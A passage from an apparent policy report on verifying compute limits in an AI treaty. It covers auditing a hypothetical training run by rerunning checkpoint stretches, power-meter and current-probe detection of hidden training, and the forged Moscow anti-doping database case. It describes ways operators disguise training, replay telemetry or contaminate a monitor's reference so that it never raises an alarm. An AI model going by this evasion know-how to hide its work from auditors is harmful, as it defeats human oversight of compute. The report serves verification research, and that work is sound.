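| Model's task | F1 score | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted with 10% fabricated | Runs accepted with 30% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle events | 0.966 | 0% | 38% | 2% |
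| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% | 4% |
| Digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs that the verifier caught with the share of rejected runs that were dishonest. A perfect verifier would score 1, and one that rejected every run would score 0.40. The verifier rejected all the runs that had reversed gradients, corrupted data or half the training missing.

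The statistical check was almost useless against fabricated logs. It rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. This was because the fabricated run's numbers came from real training. Only rerunning parts of the training exposed these runs. Rerunning alone did as well as both checks combined on two of the tasks, and slightly better on the cats-and-dogs task, where the statistical check had rejected some honest runs. A tribunal should therefore give little weight to an expert who reports only that a loss curve looks normal.

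The cats-and-dogs models also show the danger of a loose tolerance. GPUs did not repeat their calculations exactly, so the verifier allowed errors up to ten times the worst in its own honest reruns. This limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Of 45 runs in which a tenth of the training was missing, 22 passed the rerun test. In 21 of these, none of the ten stretches the verifier drew included the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier drew a stretch in which only the first 35 of the 50 steps were real, but the rerun's error of 0.58 was under that verifier's limit of 0.65.

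### How many stretches to rerun

A verifier can make bad luck of this kind as rare as it likes by drawing more stretches. If the operator fabricated a share $s$ of them, each random draw has a chance of $1-s$ of landing on a real one. The chance that all $k$ draws do so is at most $(1-s)^k$, which gives

$$P(\text{detection}) \geq 1-(1-s)^k$$

If a tenth of the run is fabricated, a verifier who reruns ten randomly chosen stretches catches the operator about 65 per cent of the time. The verifier needs 44 stretches to reach 99 per cent, because the chance that all 44 miss the fabricated part is $0.9^{44}$, just under 0.01. These figures assume that rerunning a fabricated stretch always exposes it.

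| Share fabricated | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* for a treaty system that samples records of a data centre's traffic. They calculate that if 0.1 per cent of the records were misreported, 3,200 draws would catch it with 96 per cent confidence.

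These numbers do not grow with the length of the run, so the verifier can rerun a smaller share of a longer run. But they hold only if the operator seals the whole run before it can learn which stretches the verifier will draw. If the verifier announces a fixed number of draws during training, the operator can wait for the last one and then safely fabricate the rest of the run. *SciCheck* suggests giving every stretch the same independent chance of selection, so the operator never knows that the draws are over.

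Sampling is unlikely to catch a single bad stretch. If an operator trained on attack code in only one of 8,640 stretches, a random sample of 44 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. The verifier would need another reason to look there, such as a sudden jump in the weights or a tip from an engineer.

### The bill for a frontier run

The full procedure in *SciCheck* required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained a complete model for comparison. Nobody could do this routinely for frontier models. Choi and colleagues note that a government that retrained everything would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. But the reruns in *SciCheck* took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. A verifier could skip the comparison run and set its tolerance from a short sample of honest training,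 as *OVIG* did with the first 100 steps.

If R-12 ran for 60 days on 10,000 chips and saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, its checkpoints would divide it into 8,640 stretches. A verifier with 1,000 chips of the same type, used equally efficiently, would need 100 minutes to rerun one stretch. It could rerun 44 in about three days and 459 in about 32 days, which is quick by the standards of international courts.

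Storage is a bigger problem. Each full checkpoint takes 5.67 terabytes, so keeping all of them would require about 49 petabytes. Saving checkpoints hourly would reduce this to about 8 petabytes, but each rerun would take six times as long. The operator could instead seal each day's checkpoints, then learn which stretches the verifier had drawn that day and delete the rest. But an expert in a later dispute could then examine only those stretches.

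R-12 has about 800,000 times as many weights as the largest model in *SciCheck*, and about 250 times as many as the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained. The sampling formula works for models of any size, but it is uncertain whether a rerun can distinguish ordinary drift from slight tampering when thousands of chips share the work. Making training exactly repeatable would largely resolve this. The growing use of this practice in industry is encouraging, but a treaty would have to require it before training started.

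The expert also needs suitable machines. If the operator trained on chips that nobody else can buy, the rerun might have to take place on the accused state's own cluster, where the state could interfere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Shavit's alternative, a neutral cluster that both sides trust. This cluster would need chips that could reproduce the operator's results, and the operator would have to bring its weights and data to it.

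A successful rerun does not establish when or where the training happened. The transcript of a spring run would replay correctly even if it were presented as a summer run. A genuine transcript that covered only the first 30 days of a 60-day run would also replay correctly. Neither transcript would contain fabricated training, so the expert would find nothing wrong however many stretches they reran.

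## The case for trusting only instruments outside the operator's control

Rerunning part of R-12 can show that the declared data produce the declared weights, but not that the cluster stopped training on day 30. An electricity reading from day 45 could help establish whether it did, provided the operator was not involved in producing the reading.

On the strictest view of training records, everything the cluster's software reports is the accused party's own statement, because whoever runs the machines can make the software report any number. A tribunal should therefore rely on instruments that the verifier owns and the operator cannot touch, such as a current probe on a chip's power cable or a meter on the line into the building. These instruments can measure the great deal of electricity that training a large model requires, whereas a log can be forged without running any chips.

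Baker and colleagues also argue that manufacturers have a commercial reason to neglect security features built into AI chips, because adding them can slow the chip or delay its release. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas a verifier could attach separate sensors to chips already installed.

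### Why training shows in the power supply

When a finished model answers a question, which is called inference, the chip makes only a forward pass, running the text through the layers of weights to get a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

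Training on many chips adds a slower and larger pulse in power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second. The chips compute at high power, then exchange their gradients at lower power, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. In published measurements, power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

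The chips' power draw rises and falls together, so the swing from 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one chip. Independent fluctuations would partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold, the square root of 10,000. Servers that answer users receive requests at irregular times, so their power draw has no regular cycle.

### Readings from inside the chip

The chips' own sensors also pick up these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of a chip's built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The hardest disguises came from an evader who had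 studied the classifier's inner workings. The classifier detected between 43 and 87 per cent of training runs hidden this way when it had not seen the disguise before.

These results are useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers, who cannot alter the counters, but much less useful against a state that owns the cluster. Rahman and Tajdari say that the results hold only if the operator cannot interfere with the counters, a key inside the hardware signs every reading, and the verifier can confirm that the approved monitoring program is running. Without the first protection, the operator's software can return false values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could also replay readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one runs. A better classifier would not detect this, because the replayed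 readings would be genuine.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that an auditor could own. It is a flexible coil that goes around the chip's power cables and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current, so the auditor needs no access to the software. They attached one to a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each answering prompts and training in three ways, and 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

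The classifier first decided whether the chip was doing AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen before, whereas always answering "training" would have scored 55 per cent. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. The probe took 10 million samples a second, but accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the data were thinned to 38,000 samples a second, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

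They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the classifier's training data. The classifier detected training in at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises, and in 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the optimizer update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do worse against a new one. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in the models they timed. A 60-day run would therefore take between about 83 and 195 days, which would give a verifier more time to notice it.

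*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the operator declares what a chip will be doing, the verifier records the current during that work, and a program later flags anything that looks different. The method does not try to recognize training. Kimpson's results are more encouraging than the 2024 assessment in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which judged that classifying work from power readings would probably be difficult against a state, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code.

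Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. A program scored the measurements in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The program detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

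The false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generating answers for less than half an hour. The program raised no alarms during that time, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. The model also had only 168 million weights, and the disguises did not adapt to the program.

An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared but ordinary scientific computing kept the alarm on 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A tribunal could reasonably ask the operator to explain an alarm, but should not treat it as a finding that a model was trained.

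### One meter for a whole building

A cluster the size of R-12's would need 10,000 probes to cover every chip. One meter on the building's supply would be much easier to install and guard, but it would be useful only if the one-second pulse were still visible there. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this in simulation because they had no measured data from a large facility. They took the power pattern of training from a published model and built their own model of inference.

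The main difficulty is that the pulse drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and looked for the best slowly moving line through them:

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_{k_j,\,j} \;-\; \sum_{j=2}^{36} |k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

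Here $k_j$ is the line's frequency in frame $j$, counted in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second, and $L$ measures how far the signal at that frequency exceeds the frame's usual level. A line scores well by staying on a strong signal and loses a point for every step it jumps. The pulse of training gives a high score even when it drifts, while inference produces no strong signal that a line can follow for long.

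The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings without the large training run. Under moderate drift, the detection rate of a fixed-frequency test fell to 23 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection dropped to 32 per cent, because each reading then covers a whole cycle and the peaks and troughs cancel. A billing meter that reports every 15 minutes could not detect runs this way, although it could still show that a supposedly idle building was busy.

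The most effective disguise tested escaped detection in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method caught 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. About 25 of the 200 simulated runs would probably have escaped no matter how long the meter recorded. In a small real training experiment, the disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. It is uncertain whether the increase would be the same for a frontier model.

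An accused state could also have an innocent explanation for a pulse, since servers that only read prompts under a steady load, a large batch of model evaluations and the chips' own power controls can each produce one. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand on the grid may remove the pulse before it reaches the meter, so Kimpson and colleagues suggest a second meter on the chips' side of that equipment. Until someone tests the method on a real cluster, a tribunal should treat the 96 per cent as a prediction.

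### How much computing a meter can rule out

A treaty that caps the total computation in a run asks how much work the chips did. Energy seems a natural measure, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the energy that a chip uses as

$$E = r_{\text{dec}}\,C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\text{hid}} + E_0$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ and $C_{\text{hid}}$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, each $r$ is the energy per operation, and $E_0$ is what the chip uses without computing anything. The verifier measures only $E$. If the energy per operation were constant, the hidden work would follow by subtraction. But on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how many digits the chip keeps. Even after a verifier has confirmed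 the number format of the declared work, the cost could lie anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

That uncertainty leaves room for hidden work. The largest amount that the meter cannot exclude, as a multiple of everything the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, is

$$\beta = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hid}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

The declared work uses a share $h$ of the chip's capacity. The first expression is the hidden work that unexplained energy could power, where $b$ allows for uncertainty about $E_0$. The second is the hidden work that would fit in the remaining time, where $\gamma$ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. In the worst case, $h$ is 0.42. With $r_{\text{hid}}$ at 0.51 picojoules, $b$ at 0.26 and $\gamma$ at 2, both expressions come to about 1.16. So the meter could not rule out hidden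 work greater than the chip's entire capacity in the declared format.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic. It sets every unknown to the value most favorable to a cheat, and perhaps no real schedule could combine all of those values. In an actual test, however, a run with hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity used the same energy as an honest run. The true limit for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far additional knowledge would lower the upper figure.

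| What the verifier knows or assumes, added in turn | Hidden work that power cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded and working throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

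If the last figure applied to each of R-12's 10,000 chips, the hidden work could equal about three and a half days of the whole cluster at full speed, out of 60. That might be tolerable under a cap on very large runs. But Kimpson and colleagues derive no bound for many chips together. The figure also depends on establishing the chips' speed from outside, and no method of doing so is ready for use. Without one, rerunning the declared work leaves the figure at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, which is reasonable in a laboratory. A meter on the supply line would also include cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the bound.

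Power readings are therefore much better evidence of the kind of work than of the amount. The probes on the H200 measured only changes in the current, not its steady level, and those changes were enough to identify training. If the treaty limits a run to 30 days, a clear training pulse on day 45 is strong evidence of a breach, subject to the innocent explanations. The same reading helps much less if the treaty limits the number of operations. Baker and colleagues suggest counting the hours that chips were active, a cruder measure that many instruments can provide and that cloud companies already use for billing. A tribunal could then compare those hours with the operator's job records.

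Power readings also cannot replace the other records under a ban on training with attack code. A tribunal that admitted only outside measurements could find that a state had trained a model, but not whether the training was forbidden.

### A meter both sides can accept

A device that the verifier installs in a rival's data centre could contain a transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published design. The operator could keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take a random sample apart. Inspectors would read the stored data on site with the operator's staff present, as international nuclear inspectors do.

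The verifier needs to know that nobody has opened or bypassed the meter. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could also check whether the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building fit the measured power. A tribunal would need the records of every inspection, because a state could otherwise claim that an incriminating reading came from a faulty or rigged device.

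A meter, like a seal, provides no evidence about the period before it was installed. If a training run took place last year, before the meter was installed, a tribunal would have only the readings that the power company kept.

### Custody of the reference recording

Kimpson's method depends on the reference, the set of recordings that shows what declared work looks like. The program learned the normal pattern from one part of the reference and used the other part to set how unusual a window had to be to count as suspicious. Kimpson then altered the reference to see how the method would fail.

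| Reference | Hidden training on the test day | Alarms during declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | None while generating answers, one while idle |
| Only the generating of answers, in both parts | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | On for 99.97 per cent of idle time |
| Only the generating of answers for the pattern, with idle time added for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | None |

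The almost continuous alarm in the second case is a nuisance, but everyone can tell that something is wrong. It can happen without any cheating if inspectors forget to include a declared workload in the reference, so an innocent state also has an interest in keeping the reference complete.

The third case is far more dangerous, because the monitor never raised an alarm and an inspector could easily mistake that for proof of compliance. The program scored idle time as so unusual that including it pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training as well.

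An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the verifier makes the reference. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid one of Kimpson's test runs, again with no extra alarms. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on work that the verifier knows to be training. That test exposed the fault in the third case, where the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. It did not expose the 90 seconds of contamination, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles what a cheating operator would hide.

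A reference recording therefore needs a chain of custody at least as careful as the one for the checkpoint from R-12. The custody record should state who attached the probe and to which cable, what work the operator declared, when the recording began and ended, and who was present throughout. The verifier should seal the recording the same day.

Even with a perfect custody record, inspectors standing beside a server cannot tell what its chips are computing. Kimpson says the verifier needs recordings made while the operator cannot train, but does not explain how to guarantee this. One possibility is to seal the inputs and outputs of the declared work during the recording and rerun a sample afterwards, although a match would not show that the chip did nothing else. Baker and colleagues propose making the reference recordings on the verifier's own chips. The operator could not then contaminate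 them, but the recorded patterns would also have to hold for the operator's chips. Kimpson notes a similar problem in nuclear warhead inspections, where inspectors compare each warhead with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

A reliable reference has to span several sessions. In a rough check, references that Kimpson made from a few minutes of a single day's work flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. An operator that serves many models would also have to declare and record each kind of work, and every new recording would give it another chance to contaminate the reference.

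## Can forged machine records survive expert examination? The Moscow laboratory database

No tribunal has ruled on forged training records. The closest precedent for a dispute about R-12 concerns a forged laboratory database. In *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided in December 2020 whether the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had received a genuine copy of the records of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. Russian authorities had controlled the laboratory's machines since 2016, and an international rule required delivery of the data.

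### A leaked copy and a duty to deliver the original

The Moscow laboratory tested athletes' urine and kept the results in a database. In 2016 its former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, publicly described a state doping scheme. Richard McLaren, who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), reported that a deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" an athlete whose first test looked positive. Staff then reported the sample as clean and changed the database to match. McLaren asked for the laboratory's server data but could not get it.

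WADA obtained a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database from a whistleblower on 30 October 2017, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport award *CAS 2024/A/10388*. The copy covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015 and contained suspicious initial results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. WADA wanted the original data to work out which of these were real positives.

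In September 2018, WADA readmitted the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA), which it had declared non-compliant three years earlier, on condition that RUSADA and the Russian sports ministry "procure" the delivery of the authentic data by 31 December. A WADA team arrived on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on terms of access. A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes, about as much as four full checkpoints of R-12. The copies included disk space that the computers treated as empty.

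WADA's investigators and forensic experts from the University of Lausanne then compared the copy WADA had collected in Moscow with the leaked one. Some positive findings in the leaked copy were missing from the Moscow copy.

### What the administrator did, and the reasons he gave

On 17 December 2018, the day the first team landed, the laboratory's system administrator, Evgeniy Mochalov, set the database server's clock back to November 2015. He deleted and created files while the clock was wrong, and he also deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote the disk's free space with zeros. On 8 January he set the clock to May 2015 and replaced the whole database with an earlier version. On 16 January, while WADA's team was still copying, he back-dated another server and wiped its free space too. WADA argued that the false dates would make the changes appear to date from Rodchenkov's time as director.

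RUSADA's lawyers accepted that Mochalov had done these things but said he was only keeping the system running. The table lists the main disputes.

| Alteration | Trace | Innocent explanation | Panel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records: the backups, and about 20,000 files and folders in January | Recovered backups from 6 and 9 January gave different results for the same samples | He needed disk space, and he tidied the files every January | About 93 per cent of the disk was already free, and experts found no similar deletions in earlier years |
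| Replaced database | Remains of the old database and of scripts for changing dates; a clock set to 1 August instead of 8 January | He had overwritten the database by accident, was restoring a backup, and changed the clock to cure a fault | A technical report that RUSADA itself filed found no sign of instability |
| Missing command logs | Other traces of commands that no longer appeared in the logs | He removed unusual commands to avoid confusion or running them again by mistake | He would have recorded such important work and told WADA about it |
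| Planted messages | Numbers out of order, text stored in two pieces, and an older log with different words | The messages matched in every version of the database on the server | A Russian specialist admitted that this was true only of material nobody had deleted |

The clock error came from the order of day and month. Someone trying to restore the date 08.01.2019 had entered 01.08.2019.

The experts found most of the other traces by carving, which means searching the supposedly empty space on a disk for the remains of deleted files. When a computer deletes a file, it usually removes only the entry that records where the file is, and the contents stay on the disk until something else overwrites them. Mochalov destroyed whatever was in the areas he overwrote with zeros on 17 December, but the panel's findings include no second wipe of that disk after the changes in January. The experts could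 therefore recover parts of the database that he had just replaced.

The recovered backup of 6 January still contained a confirmed finding of furosemide, a banned diuretic, in a skater's sample from 2012. In the backup of 9 January, that finding was missing, a curler's sample had lost its confirmation of an abnormal testosterone ratio, and a track and field athlete's ratio had changed from more than 4:1 to 2.3:1, below the level that called for further investigation. According to WADA, the earlier backup matched the leaked copy and the later one matched the version its team collected.

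### The planted messages

Laboratory staff could send each other short messages through the database. In August 2019, Russia's sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, told WADA that some of these messages showed Rodchenkov and a deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, extorting money from athletes by threatening to falsify their results. If true, this might explain why the leaked copy contained so many suspicious findings.

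The experts compared the messages in the Moscow version with those in the leaked copy. Three had different contents, ten appeared only in the Moscow version, and 25 appeared only in the leaked copy. Those 25 implicated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the head of sample reception, who had given evidence against Rodchenkov's account in other cases.

In the leaked copy, message 309 is from Kudryavtsev to Sobolevsky and reads, in translation, "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the Moscow version, message 309 is from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov and describes, in several sentences, a scheme to make samples look dirty and collect bonuses from athletes and trainers.

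The experts could show without the leaked copy that the three messages were false. The database numbered messages in sequence, but when the experts sorted all the messages by time, the numbers of these three were out of order. At least one new text was too long for the space the original had occupied, so the database had stored it in two pieces, which the experts saw nowhere else. The database also kept a log of every user's actions, including the text of messages. Someone had deleted the relevant log entries, but the experts recovered them from the disk and found the original words. They used the order in which the database had written its entries to date the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

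The panel turned to the leaked copy only after accepting these three alterations. It used the copy as support for WADA's allegations about the ten extra messages and the 25 missing ones, and found that someone had deliberately forged or deleted all of them. Once it knew that somebody had planted evidence, the panel was much less willing to believe that the deletions in the rest of the case were routine maintenance.

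### RUSADA's defence

RUSADA had never controlled the data, and WADA knew this when it set the condition. The Russian Investigative Committee, a federal police body under the president, controlled the laboratory. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of changing anything. The panel still held RUSADA responsible, because RUSADA had accepted a duty to achieve a result that depended on others, and the rules said that government interference was no excuse. The panel reasoned that otherwise an unscrupulous government could ruin its country's anti-doping work without consequences.

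A state accused of running R-12 could hardly use this defence, because it would be responsible for the acts of its own ministries and police. A company whose servers the government had seized would be in much the same position as RUSADA. A treaty that imposed duties directly on companies would therefore need a rule on whether companies were liable for what officials did.

RUSADA's objections to the leaked copy were stronger. WADA produced no chain of custody for it and withheld two of its files to protect a confidential witness. The panel twice refused to order their release. RUSADA's forensic expert, Paul Wang, said WADA's analysis assumed the copy was genuine. RUSADA added that people had logged in to the laboratory's database remotely hundreds of times before June 2016, so somebody could have tampered with the data before the whistleblower copied it. Russian specialists also said the copy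 came from a different version of the database software.

The panel answered that it could find a breach without the copy. The copy's authenticity was also supported by matching material in the deleted space of a Moscow server, which turned up after WADA had obtained the copy in 2017. The Russian authorities had controlled that server throughout. At the hearing, WADA's lawyer asked Wang for any explanation, even a theoretical one, other than that the copy was genuine. Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have put the material there, but nobody had offered evidence of that, and he eventually said, "I don't have any explanation."

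The forensic evidence established that someone changed the database in the winter of 2018–19, so the delivered version was not authentic. The match between the leaked copy and the remains on the disk does not prove that the laboratory's original results were correct, because any false positives entered by a dishonest director in 2013 would have appeared in both. Deciding whether a particular athlete had doped therefore also required judging whether the original entries were reliable.

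RUSADA also complained that it had too little time. Wang estimated that a proper analysis would take 1,200 person-days, which is 120 working days for a team of ten. RUSADA received the data in February 2020 and the hearing was in November. The panel pointed out that RUSADA only had to answer WADA's specific allegations, and that two of its witnesses had already studied the data for the Investigative Committee. It also noted Wang's evidence that RUSADA had instructed him not to analyse the data. This instruction made it hard to believe that time was the real obstacle, although a party can fairly attack its opponent's method without repeating the analysis.

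Mochalov was never questioned. On the eve of the hearing, the panel was told that he had severe pneumonia, but it received no medical evidence. It gave very little weight to his written statement and to the opinions of the Russian specialists who had relied on what he told them.

Both sides agreed on most of what had happened on the servers, so the panel mainly had to decide why Mochalov had done it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how judges would manage if two competent teams examined the same disk and disagreed about its contents, as Qatar's document examiners did about the old letters.

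### The finding and the penalties

Under the anti-doping rules, WADA had to prove that a breach was more likely than not (the balance of probabilities). RUSADA argued for full proof, the standard Swiss law normally requires, under which the panel must be convinced on objective grounds. The panel applied the rules' lower standard but said WADA had met both.

WADA had asked for four years of restrictions on Russia's part in international sport, and the panel imposed two. It also removed the Youth Olympic Games from the list of affected events, because young athletes were very unlikely to have taken part in the old scheme. WADA had wanted to exclude a very wide range of officials, including regional ministers and army officers ranked captain or above. The panel excluded only senior federal figures, members of parliament, and the staff of the Investigative Committee and the president's administrative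 directorate. Russian athletes had to compete as neutrals but, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's headnotes to the award, they could make limited use of the national colours and the name Russia. RUSADA also had to pay the fine WADA had requested, which Doping.nl, an online archive of doping cases, gives as the lower of $100,000 and 10 per cent of its 2019 income.

Neither side appealed, so no second tribunal has tested the forensic evidence. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on manipulation "flawed and one-sided" but said it would not challenge them. Sport Resolutions' *WADA confirms it did not appeal CAS decision regarding Russian Anti-Doping Agency* explains that an appeal to Switzerland's highest court could have raised only procedural matters, such as jurisdiction and the right to be heard.

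The panel also ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data. According to Athletics Illustrated, RUSADA's acting head replied that the agency had no jurisdiction over the data. An order to recover deleted checkpoints would have the same weakness if it went to a body that did not control the cluster.

### What would replace the leaked copy

The investigation would have been much harder without the leaked copy, although the panel did not need it to find a breach. The copy gave WADA grounds to press for the original data and showed the experts which samples and messages to examine. The findings about 35 of the 38 disputed messages also relied on it. Without it, the experts might still have noticed that three messages out of more than 11,000 had strange numbers, especially since Kolobkov's letter had drawn attention to the supposed extortion. But they would have had much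 more trouble noticing that 25 messages were missing.

For R-12, the nearest equivalent would be a defector's copy of the scheduler's database, or a training log that an outside company hosted during the run. A hash committed early could partly replace such a copy without a leak. But a hash of the Moscow database would have shown only that someone had changed it, and the 25 missing messages could not have been recovered from it. Scheduler entries and training logs are small, so a treaty could require operators to deposit encrypted copies along with the hashes, though the operator would still have to hand over the key in a dispute.

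### Traces that a cluster would keep

Some of the Moscow traces have close counterparts in a cluster. Schedulers commonly number jobs in the order people submit them. If R-12 ran as 40 jobs and the operator deleted the 20 that came after day 30, the job numbers would have gaps. If the operator filled the gaps with invented jobs and chose their times carelessly, the numbers would be out of order, as the three messages were. Many databases also keep a log of recent changes, much like the laboratory's log of user actions.

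An expert could use only the traces that inspectors had copied. WADA's team copied disks. An exported file of the database's current contents would have preserved the odd message numbers, but not the deleted log entries, the recovered backups or the split text. Inspectors copying checkpoints from a large cluster would probably receive that kind of export, but the scheduler's database may sit on just a few servers, and a treaty could give inspectors the right to copy those servers' disks in full.

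Some files would give an expert much less evidence to examine. RUSADA pointed out that WADA's own experts had no forensic way to tell whether someone had manipulated a raw data file from the testing instruments. An expert would have the same difficulty with a plain-text training log, and a forger can create a new one on a clean disk.

A patient operator could do the same with a database. It could build a new one from a script, enter every false record in the right order, and destroy the old disk, rather than edit the live version days before an inspection. The Moscow case provides a little evidence that this is harder than it sounds. In October 2019, nine months after the copying, the sports ministry sent WADA another hard drive, with backups that supposedly came from Mochalov's computer. WADA's experts concluded that someone had fabricated these backups, which contained the planted messages,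 and had altered the material only days before delivery. RUSADA did not rely on the drive at the hearing. The evidence is limited because the experts already knew exactly which messages to look for when they examined the drive.

One exposed forgery also cannot show how often experts detect forgeries, because if another laboratory had altered its database well enough to fool everyone, there would have been no case.

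### A tribunal with neither

If nobody had leaked a copy of R-12's records and the operator had left no useful traces, the tribunal would have a tidy database and perhaps a disk full of zeros. The zeros would suggest that someone had erased data, but would not show what the data was. In Moscow, the planted messages helped the panel infer a dishonest purpose. If a state deleted records without inventing any, judges would have less reason to reject an innocent explanation.

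RUSADA argued that none of the changes had affected any relevant test results. The panel rejected this argument, but said it did not strictly need to decide this, because the condition required the data to be authentic. A treaty could likewise require operators to deliver complete and unaltered records. A tribunal could then find a breach without deciding whether R-12 had continued past day 30.

Such a treaty should also require operators to stop altering records once they are notified of an inspection, and to report any unavoidable maintenance immediately. The panel thought the failure to tell WADA about such extensive work was enough by itself to reject Mochalov's explanations. That reasoning could be unfair to the operator of a busy cluster, where software deletes old files every day, unless the operator knew beforehand what it had to preserve and report.

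A separate duty to deliver authentic records works only if the penalty for breaking it is severe enough. If a treaty punished falsified records less severely than a forbidden training run, a guilty state would do better to destroy the evidence and accept the smaller penalty. In the Moscow case, the panel acknowledged that, because of the deletions, nobody would ever know how many athletes or officials had escaped detection.

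## Do the losses, checkpoints, job records and power readings agree, and is anything missing?

WADA's experts could compare two copies of the Moscow database. An expert who has only the operator's copy of R-12's records can still check those records against each other, because a training run leaves traces in several places. Each step takes time, electricity and a batch of data, and each checkpoint takes up disk space. If the operator cut or invented part of one record, the others may no longer match it. But genuine records disagree too, so the expert has to know how much disagreement can result from crashes, rounding and careless bookkeeping.

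### Comparing the records in pairs

The loss is a good place to start because the expert can recompute it. The expert loads the checkpoint for step 300,000, runs the model on the next batch in the declared order, and compares the resulting loss with the one in the training log. This requires only a forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of a training step. If R-12 saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, testing all 8,640 of them would take about 0.33 per cent of the original computation, or two days on 1,000 chips.

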